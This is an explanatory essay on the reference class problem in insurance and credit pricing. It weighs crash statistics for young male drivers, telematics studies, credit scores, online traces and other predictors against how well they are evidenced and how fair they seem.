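An easier question is how much evidence an estimate rests on, which John Maynard Keynes called the weight of the evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed and is equally likely to have any bias. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, that probability rises to 50.5 percent for the first coin and 92 percent for the second.

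The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a probability resilient if it would move little when someone learned more. He measured this as

resilience = 1 − the largest change that any of the new facts would produce

The facts have to come from a list chosen in advance. For a driver in group A, the probability of a claim is 0.09. It becomes 0.10 if the insurer learns that the driver's mileage is high, or 0.05 if it is low. The largest change is 0.04, so the resilience is 0.96. For a high-mileage driver whose group is unknown, the probability is 0.10, and learning the group doesn't change it. The resilience is therefore 1, though it would be lower if night driving were on the list.

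More records don't necessarily make an estimate more resilient. Records on a million drivers from group A would make the 9 percent figure very precise, but checking one driver's odometer could still change the estimate for that driver to 5 percent. That is a good reason to check the odometer before setting a price. But if an insurer has to quote a price today and can't learn the mileage, 9 percent is the best estimate it has.

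### Does knowing the causes settle it?

Someone who knew exactly why accidents happen would seem to know which group to put a driver in, and causal knowledge certainly rules out some groups. Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, and defines the ideal reference class as the people or things that share all the relevant features. By that test, a house's street number would be relevant to its price if the two happened to be correlated in last year's sales, but anyone who understands what buyers pay for would ignore it. An insurer with causal knowledge would also know which column to read in the table about the driving course.

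Knowing the causes often makes the list of relevant features longer. Accidents depend on mileage, darkness, weather, alcohol, phones, fatigue, experience and other drivers. Twenty yes-or-no factors divide drivers into more than a million classes, so an insurer with a million customers would have an average of about one driver in each. Even if every factor were a genuine cause, the insurer would have too few drivers in each class to calculate a usable accident rate.

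Many causes are also hard to measure. An insurer may know that tired drivers have more accidents without knowing which of its customers are tired. If members of group A are tired more often, they will have more accidents than other drivers with the same mileage, and the group label will again help predict claims. An insurer that understands this and cares only about accuracy has a reason to keep using the label.

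An unmeasured cause can also make the comparison within mileage bands misleading. If cautious people are more likely to take the driving course, and would have had fewer accidents anyway, the course will look more effective in the table than it is. Weinberger notes that when two things share an unmeasured cause, we may not be able to tell how much one affects the other, even if we know the frequencies perfectly.

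For prediction alone, knowing a correlation can be more useful than knowing a cause. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but a sailor would rather have a barometer than an excellent theory of storms and no instruments.

### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Franklin defends a version of this rule that narrows the class only by relevant features and widens it if it contains too few cases. Franklin points out that people and animals judge risks from frequencies all the time, and would not survive if they couldn't tell relevant classes from irrelevant ones. Hu regards the rule as a partial heuristic at best. Survival is also a fairly low standard, since it only requires judgments that are good enough on average, and a driver may reasonably complain about a price that is right only on average.

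How much data is enough depends on how different the classes are. Suppose an insurer knows that the claim rate in a large class is 6 percent, and the true rate in a narrower class is 9 percent. If it uses the large class, it will be wrong by 3 percentage points. If it uses *n* records from the narrower class, the typical error from chance is

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ *n*)

This error is about 9 points with 10 records, 3 points with 91 and 1 point with about 800. The narrower class is therefore the better choice once it has more than about 91 records. In practice the insurer doesn't know the true rate, so it has to estimate how far such classes usually differ. Edward Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* recommends that courts borrow statisticians' model-selection methods, which weigh the benefit of extra detail against the noise it adds.

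The insurer can also combine both classes in a weighted average, as in the Phelps model. If narrow classes typically differ from the large one by 3 points, the 91 records should get about half the weight. If 12 percent of those 91 drivers had made claims, the estimate would be about 9 percent.

Having many customers can also help an insurer resolve disagreements between pricing models. Suppose two models fit the records for every group checked so far, but for 2,000 drivers, one predicts a claim rate of 9 percent and the other 6 percent. Those drivers are a reference class too. If 170 of them (8.5 percent) make claims, the second model is clearly wrong about them, and the insurer can correct it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, whose 2023 paper Hu cites, turned this into a procedure that repeats such corrections until the two models agree about nearly everyone. Hu accepts that checking more groups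 can make predictions more accurate, but denies that it gives an individual's score a single correct meaning.

The rule helps least with people who have unusual combinations of features. When two classes overlap and there are no figures for the overlap, as with Tex, neither class is narrower than the other. Reichenbach thought the only option was to collect more data. Insurers have few records of 70-year-olds who passed the driving test last year, so an insurer may have to choose between the rate for 70-year-olds and the rate for new drivers.

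## Why are young male drivers charged more?

Insurers have decades of records on young men but few on newly licensed 70-year-olds. Around 2001, the Ontario Human Rights Commission found that Canadian car insurers set prices in quite different ways, but all changed their rates at age 25.

*Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers* (2026) contains the most recent US crash figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compiled them from government records. In 2024, 9.2 of every 100,000 men aged 16 to 19 died while driving a car or other passenger vehicle, compared with 2.9 of every 100,000 women of that age. Among people aged 30 to 59, the figures were 8.4 for men and 3.1 for women. Teenage men therefore died about three times as often per person as teenage women, but only slightly more often than middle-aged men.

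These rates count everyone of a given age, including people who don't drive. The latest estimates of how far people drive are for 2022. The table shows how many drivers were in fatal crashes that year, including drivers who survived. The rates per person use 2023 population figures from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2023 Males and females* (2025).

| Drivers | In fatal crashes, per 100,000 people | In fatal crashes, per 100 million miles |
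|---|---|---|
| Men 16–19 | 25 | 9.2 |
| Women 16–19 | 11 | 5.2 |
| Men 20–29 | 32 | 7.0 |
| Women 20–29 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Men 30–59 | 23 | 2.2 |
| Women 30–59 | 11 | 1.4 |

The age gap in fatal crashes is much wider per mile driven than per person. Teenage men are in 1.1 times as many fatal crashes per person as men aged 30 to 59, but 4.1 times as many per mile, because they drive much less. The gap between teenage men and teenage women shrinks from 2.3 times per person to 1.8 times per mile. Among people in their twenties, men are in 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as women by either measure, because men and women of that age drive almost the same distance.

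Even the narrowing of the gap among teenagers is uncertain. In the 2016–17 travel survey, teenage men and women drove about equally far, and men had 1.9 times as many fatal crashes per mile. By 2022, the estimated distance driven by teenage women had fallen by 41 percent but their fatal crashes by only 7 percent, which suggests the mileage estimates are rough.

British figures show a similar age gap. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), male car drivers aged 17 to 24 had four times as many deaths and serious injuries per mile in 2024 as all car drivers over 25. The gap extends beyond serious crashes. The *Young car drivers factsheet* for England counts 1,912 drivers aged 17 to 24 in reported collisions per billion miles in 2016, compared with 367 drivers aged 66 to 70.

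The difference between the sexes depends on how serious the crash is. The Department for Transport concluded in evidence to Parliament that young women were as likely as young men to be injured in a collision, but men made up 80 percent of the young car drivers who died in 2016.

### Why young drivers crash more

British police record the factors they think contributed to a crash. The table shows how often they recorded some of these factors for cars in fatal or serious collisions between 2020 and 2024.

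| Factor | Drivers aged 17–24 | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, dangerous or reckless | 24% | 12% |
| Ineffective observation | 24% | 24% |
| Too fast for the conditions | 20% | 9% |
| Over the speed limit | 12% | 4% |
| Inexperienced or learner | 9% | 1% |
| Affected by alcohol | 7% | 4% |

The Department for Transport warns that these are quick opinions, probably affected by officers' preconceptions. An officer who expects young drivers to be reckless may be more likely to record recklessness, so the table is weak evidence by itself.

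The evidence about inexperience is better. Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2017), in *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing*, studied the claims of young Belgian drivers. When they used a statistical method to select between a driver's age and the number of years since the driver got a license, it selected the years since licensing. The risk was highest for the newest drivers. Age may still matter in its own right, but it added little in a group where nearly everyone was young.

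Night driving is more dangerous for everyone, and a large share of young people's crashes happen at night. In the United States, 44 percent of the teenagers who died in crashes in 2024 died between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. But the hour is partly a proxy for factors such as tiredness, drinking and having friends in the car.

Casualty figures alone don't show whether passengers affect how young people drive. In Britain, the young driver's passengers make up 21 percent of the people killed or seriously injured in young drivers' crashes, while passengers account for 14 percent in other drivers' crashes. The difference may arise because friends distract the driver, or only because young drivers carry more people who could be hurt. Similarly, 58 percent of the teenage passengers who died in US cars in 2024 were riding with a teenage driver, but that would be unsurprising even if passengers had no effect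 on driving.

Alcohol explains less of the age gap than you might expect. IIHS reports that young people are less likely than adults to drive after drinking, though their risk rises more when they do. About 20 percent of 16- and 17-year-old drivers who died in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent, the legal limit in most states. For drivers of all ages, the share in 2023 was 31 percent.

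Seat belts affect who survives a crash. In England, 17 percent of the young drivers in serious crashes weren't wearing one, compared with 12 percent of drivers aged 25 to 49. In the United States, about 45 percent of the drivers aged 16 to 19 who died in crashes in 2024 were unbelted, slightly less than the 48 percent among those aged 30 to 59. So belt use can't explain why American teenagers die more often per mile than middle-aged drivers.

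Many people also attribute young drivers' crashes to their stage of development. Sensation-seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences, tends to peak around the late teens, and the parts of the brain that restrain impulses keep developing into the twenties. This would explain speeding and recklessness, but crash records don't measure either trait, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

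### Why men crash more than women

Inexperience can't explain the difference between the sexes, because young men and women start driving at about the same age. The other mechanisms can explain it to varying degrees.

Speeding is one reason more men than women drive in fatal crashes, but it explains only a small part of the difference. In 2015, US police recorded speeding for 20 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women who drove in fatal crashes. There were 2.2 times as many men as women among these drivers, and leaving out everyone recorded as speeding only reduces the ratio to 2.0.

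Alcohol also explains only part of the gap between men and women. Among drivers who died in 2023, 33 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent or more. Overall, 2.5 times as many men died as women, and among drivers below that level, 2.2 times as many did. These figures cover all ages and don't adjust for distance driven, so part of the remaining gap is due to men driving more.

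Men are also less likely to wear seat belts, and they score higher on average in surveys of sensation-seeking. According to IIHS, women are more likely than men to die in a crash of the same severity, so differences in physical fragility would, if anything, make the gap smaller.

### What happened when the law restricted young drivers?

Crash records show that young drivers have more crashes at night, but they don't show whether keeping those drivers off the road at night would help. Graduated licensing tests this. A new driver must first practice with an experienced driver, then gets a license that typically limits night driving and teenage passengers, and later gets a full license. Every US state has adopted some version since the mid-1990s.

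Between 1995 and 2024, the number of US drivers aged 16 to 19 in fatal crashes fell 58 percent, from 40.9 to 17.0 per 100,000 people of that age. Among those aged 20 to 34, it fell 37 percent. If the teenage rate had also fallen by only 37 percent, about 1,600 more teenage drivers would have been in fatal crashes in 2024.

We shouldn't credit the laws with all of that. Britain has no graduated licensing, and Honest John's *Young drivers linked to disproportionately more serious casualties than older motorists* (2026) reports that the government left it out of its new road safety strategy. Yet between 2004 and 2024, deaths and serious injuries in crashes involving a young car driver fell by 61 percent there, compared with 37 percent in crashes involving other car drivers. Something other than these laws can evidently make young people's crashes fall faster than everyone else's, and one possibility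 is that fewer young people drive.

Comparing places with different laws is more informative than the raw passenger figures. IIHS cites national studies in which strong laws were associated with substantially lower rates of fatal crashes and insurance claims among the teenagers they covered. Tighter limits on night driving, tighter limits on teenage passengers and a higher licensing age each reduced crashes. But teenagers who can't go out at night or take friends along will probably drive less, so part of the reduction may come from less driving rather than safer driving.

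The effect was particularly large in Ontario, where an interim government evaluation found that the collision rate of 16-year-olds fell to about the level of drivers in general after graduated licensing began. Most 16-year-olds in the program were learners who had to have an experienced driver beside them, so the result is better evidence of the effect of supervision than of how they would drive alone. But their brains were no more mature than those of 16-year-olds a few years earlier, so if immaturity causes crashes, it does so partly through the situations in which people let the young drive.

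The Ontario evaluation also found that men still had proportionally more collisions than women, although the program had reduced the risk for new drivers of both sexes.

### Does sex still predict claims once an insurer can see the driving?

Some insurers offer a discount to customers who let them record their driving with a GPS device or phone app, a practice known as telematics. Researchers can use these records to check whether knowing a driver's sex helps an insurer predict risk once it knows how that person drives.

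In *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016) followed 8,198 Spanish drivers until the end of 2011. All the drivers were under 30 when they took out their policies in 2009.

| Average | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per day | 34.0 km | 28.1 km |
| Share of distance driven between midnight and 6 a.m. | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of distance driven above the speed limit | 9.1% | 7.1% |
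| Years of driving experience | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Ayuso and colleagues then estimated how long each driver took to have a first at-fault accident. When the model included speeding, night driving, city driving, experience and the age of the car, but not distance, men had their first accident about 11 percent sooner than otherwise similar women. Once the model also included distance per day, the difference disappeared. Men had their first accident an estimated 2 percent later, with a margin of error from 8 percent sooner to 12 percent later.

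The difference in distance driven plausibly explains the gap between the sexes. In the model, driving an extra 10 kilometers a day brings the first accident forward by about 21 percent. Men drove about 6 kilometers a day more than women, which should bring their first accident forward by 13 percent, close to the original gap.

Verbelen and colleagues got a similar result in Belgium, using records from 2010 to 2014 that covered 297 million kilometers. In a model with only traditional facts about the driver and car, women had 16 percent fewer claims than comparable men. When the model also included distance, road type and time of day, sex was no longer a useful predictor. Men drove an average of 18,570 kilometers a year and women 15,409. The recording devices didn't track speeding or braking, so the difference in claims disappeared without any information about how aggressively people drove.

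In both countries, then, once driving is measured, sex no longer seems to help predict how often young drivers claim. Experience was still important in both studies. In Belgium, driving records alone predicted claims better than the traditional facts alone, but using both worked better still.

Later work mostly agrees. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, used artificial records of 100,000 policies, modeled on those of a large Canadian insurer, and checked their results on the real ones. Data on distance, hard braking, hard acceleration and the days on which people drove greatly reduced the need for age, sex and marital status. The same data was less able to replace a customer's neighborhood and credit score, especially in the real records. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) also found that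 sex had little effect, but noted that the men and women in its data may not have differed in the first place. If they didn't, the study can't show that driving records replace sex.

Studies disagree on whether the same driving is equally risky for both sexes. A second study of Spanish drivers, *Using GPS data to analyze the distance traveled to the first accident* (Pérez Marín, 2016), found that driving patterns affected men's and women's risk differently. If so, knowing a speeding driver's sex could still help an insurer estimate their risk. But Verbelen and colleagues looked for such combined effects in their hybrid models and found none that improved the predictions.

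Sex can drop out of these models even though American men in their twenties have more than twice as many fatal crashes per mile as women. The main reason is probably that the studies count claims, and very few claims involve a death. In Britain in 2024, 479 car drivers died and 40,883 suffered slight injuries, and many more must have had a crash that hurt nobody. If men and women have equally many minor crashes per mile but men have more severe ones, distance could fully explain how often they claim without explaining how much the claims cost. An insurer's payouts depend on both. Verbelen and colleagues didn't study the cost of claims. Boucher and Pigeon did, and found that driving data reduced the need to include sex there too, but not that it removed the need.

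The drivers in these studies had also chosen to let an insurer record their driving, and may be more careful than those who refused. Ayuso and colleagues acknowledge that the Spanish study provides no evidence about replacing age, because all of its drivers were young.

### Why insurers didn't measure driving before

Canadian insurers looked for substitutes for age and sex long before GPS was cheap. In 1995 their trade association tested nine variables, including years licensed and years without a claim, and concluded that they were imperfect substitutes at best. It also rejected annual distance, now the most successful substitute, because the available data only divided drivers into those who drove a lot and those who didn't. The association had an interest in keeping prices as they were, but its conclusion was reasonable given what it could measure.

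An insurer that judged drivers by their own accidents instead would learn about them slowly, because accidents are rare. Suppose half of all young drivers have a 20 percent chance of a claim each year and the other half have a 10 percent chance. If a driver gets through a year without a claim, the probability that he belongs to the riskier half falls only from 50 to 47 percent. Distance and speed, however, can be measured every day. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (2021) summarizes a study of 6,984 European drivers under 30, which found that three months of driving data may be enough for a good estimate of risk.

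### Equal prices for men and women in the EU

Since December 2012, following the Test-Achats ruling of the EU's highest court, insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same price if they are alike in every other respect the insurer uses. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) writes the rule as an equation. If *x* stands for all the other facts about a customer, then for every *x*

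price(*x*, man) = price(*x*, woman)

The Belgian figures show roughly how this affects prices. Suppose an insurer expects to pay €1,000 a year in claims for the average young man and, because women claim 16 percent less often, €840 for the average young woman. If it insures equal numbers of each and knows nothing else about them, it has to charge everyone €920. Women then pay about 10 percent more than before, and men 8 percent less.

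An insurer with more data on its drivers can legally restore much of the price difference between men and women. EU guidelines allow insurers to use true risk factors even if they are correlated with sex. If an insurer charges by distance, men will again pay more on average because they drive farther. But a woman who drives 25,000 kilometers a year will pay more than a man who drives 10,000, which would not happen if distance were only a proxy for sex. According to Boucher and Pigeon, European insurers now rely on factors such as the make of car and the distance driven.

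Some stand-ins for sex are less defensible than distance. If men preferred black cars, and black cars had no more accidents than white ones with the same kind of driver, an insurer that charged more for black cars would be indirectly basing its prices on sex. It could discover this by looking only at men, among whom distance would still predict claims but color would not. *Balance and Fairness* suggests that a company that wants to respect the spirit of the rule should treat any factor strongly correlated with sex as sensitive in its own right, even if it is a true risk factor.

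Outsiders would struggle to detect such stand-ins. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, collected quotes for pairs of imaginary customers who differed in only one respect, such as sex. This works well for catching an insurer that breaks the equation above, but it would miss one that charges more for black cars, because both customers in a pair have the same car.

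Comparing average premiums before and after December 2012 would not isolate the effect of the rule either, because telematics was spreading at the same time. Italy passed a decree in January 2012 that encouraged insurers to offer it, and by June 2016 about 15 percent of the Italian market used it. Young drivers with recorders often got discounts unrelated to the ban.

The effect of dropping a label can depend heavily on whether an insurer has something to replace it with. A representative of a Canadian insurer told the Ontario Human Rights Commission that, in the company's test, dropping age, sex and marital status meant young single men would pay modestly less and older married men about 60 percent more. The company was arguing against a ban, so the figure deserves some suspicion. British Columbia had already gone without all three labels for years. Drivers there started at the same base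 rate and earned a discount for each year they didn't cause a crash, so young people still tended to pay more because they were new drivers.

### How good is the label?

Few group correlations have as much evidence behind them as the link between being a young man and crashing. The US death rate for men in cars has been about twice the rate for women since 1975, though both have fallen a great deal. That difference is too large and persistent to be chance, and it doesn't come from one country's way of keeping records. Researchers have also measured several of the steps that lead from being young or male to having a crash. For age, there is also evidence that crashes fall when laws interrupt some of those steps.

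The same evidence gives insurers less reason to rely on the label. If men claim more often because they drive more, a young man who seldom drives is paying for other men's mileage. How well the label predicts crashes can also change. In 1975, US teenagers were in 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per person as people aged 35 to 69. In 2024, they were in 1.3 times as many. A price difference based on the old ratio would now be far too large for the average teenager, though not for one who drives as much as an adult.

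An insurer can't measure any of this before the customer starts driving. When an 18-year-old man asks for his first quote, the company knows his age, his car, his address and perhaps how far he expects to drive. Where the law allows insurers to use it, his sex is a useful but crude guide to the rest. If he agrees to have a recorder track his driving, the company may hardly need to know his sex after three months.

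## What about inputs with no plausible mechanism?

### Credit scores in car insurance

By 2007, all the major US car insurers were using customers' credit histories in some way. They used them to predict claims rather than missed premiums, because they had found that people with poor credit make more claims. A credit-based insurance score combines facts such as late payments, bankruptcies and how close a person is to their credit limits.

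The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report to Congress, examined policies from five insurers with a combined 27 percent of the market. The tenth of customers with the lowest scores cost insurers nearly twice as much in claims for damage to other people's property as the tenth with the highest scores. They still cost 1.7 times as much after the Commission adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors. Four earlier studies had found similar links, though one used some of the same records.

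The score predicted claims within racial and ethnic groups, so it was not just a proxy for race, even though Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores on average. The link remained strong when the Commission adjusted for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income.

Several explanations are possible. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers. Money troubles may distract people while they drive, or make them more likely to file a claim for a small dent. People with low scores may drive farther, or spend less on maintaining their cars. The Commission concluded that it didn't have enough evidence to say which, if any, was correct.

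### Phones, email addresses and house numbers

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery. The shop recorded ten simple facts about each order, such as the customer's device type and email provider. A customer who still hadn't paid after three reminders counted as a default.

| Customers with a credit score | Default rate |
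|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from an Apple iOS device | 1.07% |
| Ordered from an Android device | 1.79% |
| T-Online email address | 0.51% |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |

Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a model using only these traces would pick out the defaulter 69.6 percent of the time. The credit bureau's score would do so 68.3 percent of the time, and the two together would do so 73.6 percent of the time.

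Berg and colleagues think that the traces stand in for income, character and reputation. Owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income, and a T-Online address comes with a fairly expensive internet package. People who order furniture at 3 a.m. may have less self-control. The income explanation is the best supported, because other researchers have measured the link between phones and income. But the shop didn't know its customers' incomes, so Berg and colleagues couldn't check whether the phone still predicted default once income was known.

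Some Dutch car insurers have used an input that is harder to explain, the letter after a house number. DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports that a man in The Hague paid €105 more than his neighbor for the same car insurance. The only difference was that he lived at number 83A and the neighbor at number 83. The Dutch consumers' association compared 31 insurers and found three that took account of the letter.

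One of the three, SNS Reaal, declined to give a reason, citing competition. Another insurer said premiums vary in streets with different sorts of housing. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, the lawyer and computer scientist Marvin van Bekkum says insurers point to links between house numbers and income or crime. A very high number, for example, may indicate a block of flats. These explanations are reasonable, but the €105 is a difference in price, and outsiders can't tell how much claims differ.

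### Faces and star signs

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software that estimates personality from a photograph. Its developers trained it on volunteers' photos and personality questionnaires. Its estimates correlate with people's own answers at only 0.14 to 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Guenzel and colleagues applied the software to the LinkedIn photos of 96,909 people with MBAs from US business schools. Men in the top fifth for favorable estimated personality earned 8.4 percent more in their first job than men in the bottom fifth. Among women, the difference was 11.8 percent. Adjusting for business school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photo, such as blur and smiling, reduced these differences to 4.3 and 4.7 percent. A data company had estimated the pay figures from facts such as job title, employer and location,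 so they are weak evidence about pay differences between people in the same job.

Guenzel and colleagues cite research on three possible mechanisms. Genes and hormones may each affect both face and personality, and people may grow into the personality others expect from their looks. Guenzel and colleagues left other researchers to work out which of these matters. Employers may also simply prefer some faces, in which case a photo could predict pay without predicting how well anyone works. Gizmodo dismissed the method as "AI phrenology", after the nineteenth-century practice of judging character by the shape of the skull. Guenzel and colleagues say they are not recommending the method for hiring.

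Star signs have no credible mechanism, but anyone who looks for correlations with them will find some. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, spread evenly over the twelve signs, with a true claim rate of 6 percent for each. By luck alone, the sign with the most claims will typically have a rate of about 7.3 percent, and the sign with the fewest about 4.7 percent. In 2006, Peter Austin and colleagues searched the hospital records of Ontario residents and found, for each sign, at least two diagnoses that were more common among people born under it. They then checked 24 of these links in a second group of residents, and only two were still statistically significant, which is about what luck would produce.

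### How do these inputs compare with being a young man?

| Input | Replication | Stability | Ease of manipulation | Likely confounders | Steps measured | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young male driver | Several countries, many years | Sex gap stable, age gap narrowing | Hard | Distance, experience | Several | Driving records |
| Credit score | Several US studies | May fade as the score ages | Slow | Income, distance | Few | Driving records, in part |
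| Phone and email | One shop | Probably poor | Easy for some traces | Income, fraud | Phone to income | Bank records |
| House-number letter | Insurers' own data | Unknown | Only by moving | Housing, crime | None public | Type of housing |
| Face | One large sample | Estimates similar 8 years apart | Possible with software | Photo style, employers' tastes | Weak link to personality | Work sample |
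| Star sign | Fails | None | Hard | Exact age | None | Exact age |

The link between credit scores and claims has been replicated almost as well as the link between being a young male driver and claims. The difference in claims is also large. In Belgium, by comparison, young women had only 16 percent fewer claims than comparable men. But the Federal Trade Commission compared the top and bottom tenths of customers by credit score, which gives a bigger contrast than comparing two halves, such as men and women.

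The correlations are likely to differ more in how long they last. The Commission checked claims for the six months after its main period and found that their link with credit scores had become much weaker for collision damage and somewhat weaker for damage to other people's property. It suggested that scores may become less predictive as they age. The correlation with email providers could change faster. Berg and colleagues describe Yahoo and Hotmail as outdated services that were losing users, so the people who still had those addresses in 2016 were probably not typical of those who had them in 2006. The shop's records cover only 15 months, too short a period to show how quickly the correlation changes.

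A lender can often pay for better information than an email address. In the furniture shop, adding the online traces to the credit bureau's score improved the chance of picking out the defaulter by 5.3 percentage points. In two studies of other German lenders, adding everything the bank knew, including income and account data, improved it by 8.8 and 11.9 points. The traces are most useful when a customer has no credit history, and they worked about as well for those customers as for everyone else.

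For house numbers, the better input seems easy to get. If the letter in an address matters because it indicates a flat, the insurer could ask whether the customer lives in one. It would then no longer charge someone in a detached house at number 83A as if they lived in a flat.

### Is a plausible explanation worth anything?

There are at least five plausible explanations for why credit scores are predictive, and at most one can be the main one. People can also explain a correlation whichever way it turns out. Berg and colleagues think iPhone users defaulted less often than Android users because they tend to have higher incomes, but mention that people who care about status may also be more likely to buy iPhones. If iPhone users had defaulted more often, people could easily have explained it by saying that status-seekers live beyond their means.

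The study of faces has a similar problem. Men whose faces the software rated as conscientious had faster pay growth in the five years after the MBA, while women with such faces had slower growth. Guenzel and colleagues say that the women's result has to be read alongside their higher starting pay. That may be right, but the idea that faces reveal personality would have been compatible with either result.

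A successful prediction is stronger support for an explanation if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. If a prediction has a 90 percent chance of success whether or not the explanation is right, its success adds no support. If the chance is 90 percent when the explanation is right and 10 percent when it is wrong, success multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by nine.

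The Federal Trade Commission tested whether people with low credit scores have more accidents because they neglect their cars. If so, the score should matter much less for newer cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. Among customers with the oldest cars, those with the lowest scores cost insurers 1.81 times as much as those with the highest. The ratio was 1.64 for middle-aged cars and 1.68 for the newest. Poor maintenance may explain a small part of the link, but it can't be the main reason.

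The Commission also found that, for most types of cover, the average claim from people with low scores was about the same size as everyone else's. This counts against the idea that they merely claim for smaller damage, since that would make their average claim smaller. The link between scores and claims also appears in claims for damage to other people's property, where the other driver usually has a say in whether to claim.

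Distance and careless driving don't fully explain the link either, since Boucher and Pigeon's driving data was a worse substitute for the credit score than for age and sex. But a recorder in the car doesn't measure whether the driver is paying attention, so the explanation may still be that money troubles distract people. Someone could test this by checking whether drivers have more accidents soon after losing a job, before their credit scores fall.

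Even a successful prediction may not distinguish between two explanations. Companies named after their owners tend to perform better, perhaps because the owners' reputations are at stake. Berg and colleagues predicted that customers with their own names in their email addresses would be less likely to default, and they were, by 30 percent. But 10 to 15 percent of defaults were fraud, and fraudsters often create addresses in bulk from a string of characters and consecutive numbers. Suppose half of all customers use their names and no fraudster does. If fraud makes up 15 percent of defaults, excluding it would shrink the gap from 30 percent to about 6 percent. To test the reputation explanation, the shop would have to compare only honest customers.

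Berg and colleagues found that online traces predicted later changes in customers' credit bureau scores. This suggests that the traces contain information about people's finances in general, not just something peculiar to one furniture shop, though it doesn't show what each trace reflects.

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, reports that people earn more when the personality estimated from their photo suits the demands of their occupation. A general preference for good-looking people wouldn't explain that, but employers' preference for sociable-looking salespeople might. A stronger test would be whether sociable-looking salespeople sell more.

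### Acting without an explanation

Sometimes people are right to act on a correlation long before anyone can explain it. Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10 percent of the mothers in the first clinic died, many of them from childbed fever, compared with about 4 percent in the second.

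Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, rejected several explanations, such as overcrowding, since the second clinic was more crowded. Then in 1847 a colleague died of a similar illness after a student accidentally cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis suspected that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses to the mothers, and in May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate in the first clinic fell from about 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. In 1848 it was a little over 1 percent, almost the same as in the second clinic.

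Semmelweis had only part of an explanation. He couldn't say what the doctors were carrying or how it caused the fever, and many of his colleagues didn't believe him. He was also wrong at first to think it came only from corpses. Later in 1847 the fever spread from a living patient with a discharging tumor, and he extended the washing to cover such cases.

The evidence was still strong. The clinics admitted women on alternate days, so their patients were unlikely to differ much. Each clinic had many thousands of births, which rules out chance. Most importantly, deaths fell when Semmelweis introduced hand washing to remove the suspected cause. A confounder could have produced the original gap between the clinics, but to explain the fall too, it would have had to disappear in the same weeks that the washing began. Washing was also cheap and would have done little harm if he had been wrong.

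An insurer can't run this experiment with house numbers, and doesn't need to if it only wants to predict claims. But if the letter turns out to predict nothing, the insurer's customers bear the cost, and the man at 83A has paid €105 a year for no reason.

### What do the public and legislators object to?

After the Federal Trade Commission published its report, consumer groups complained that it had approved of credit scores without finding out why they work. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that insurers could set prices by any trait, such as hair color, if they didn't have to show a connection. Hair color would also have to predict claims, but the groups were right that the insurers' argument placed no other limit on which traits insurers could use.

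Legislators had similar doubts. By June 2006, 48 US states had regulated insurers' use of credit information. Most followed a model law that lets insurers use it but forbids them to raise someone's price on that basis alone. Hawaii banned its use in car insurance, and California and Massachusetts effectively did the same.

Barbara Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines why policymakers resisted. According to The Society Pages, Kiviat reviewed thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony. The policymakers wanted to know why the scores predicted claims, not just that they did, and they objected when the answer seemed to be that customers were paying for something that wasn't their fault. Some sought exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child.

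For *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (2021), Kiviat surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults in February 2019. Respondents rated the fairness of using 16 types of data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use. Kiviat told them that, according to the companies' analysis, every type helped predict claims or defaults. The table shows the share of respondents who thought it somewhat or very fair to use some of these types.

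| Type of data | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| How sharply a person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | Not asked |
| What time of day or night a person drives | About 30% | Not asked |

The same information can therefore seem fair in one market and unfair in another, even when people are told that it is predictive in both. Those who approved of an input usually said it was related to the outcome. Some cited the statistics, but many more gave their own reason, such as that a person who is responsible with credit is probably a responsible driver.

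The most common reason people gave for disapproving was that the input lumped together people who deserved different treatment. One respondent wrote about driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." This is a moral version of the reference class problem. These respondents accepted that companies group people, but wanted the groups to separate the blameless from the blameworthy.

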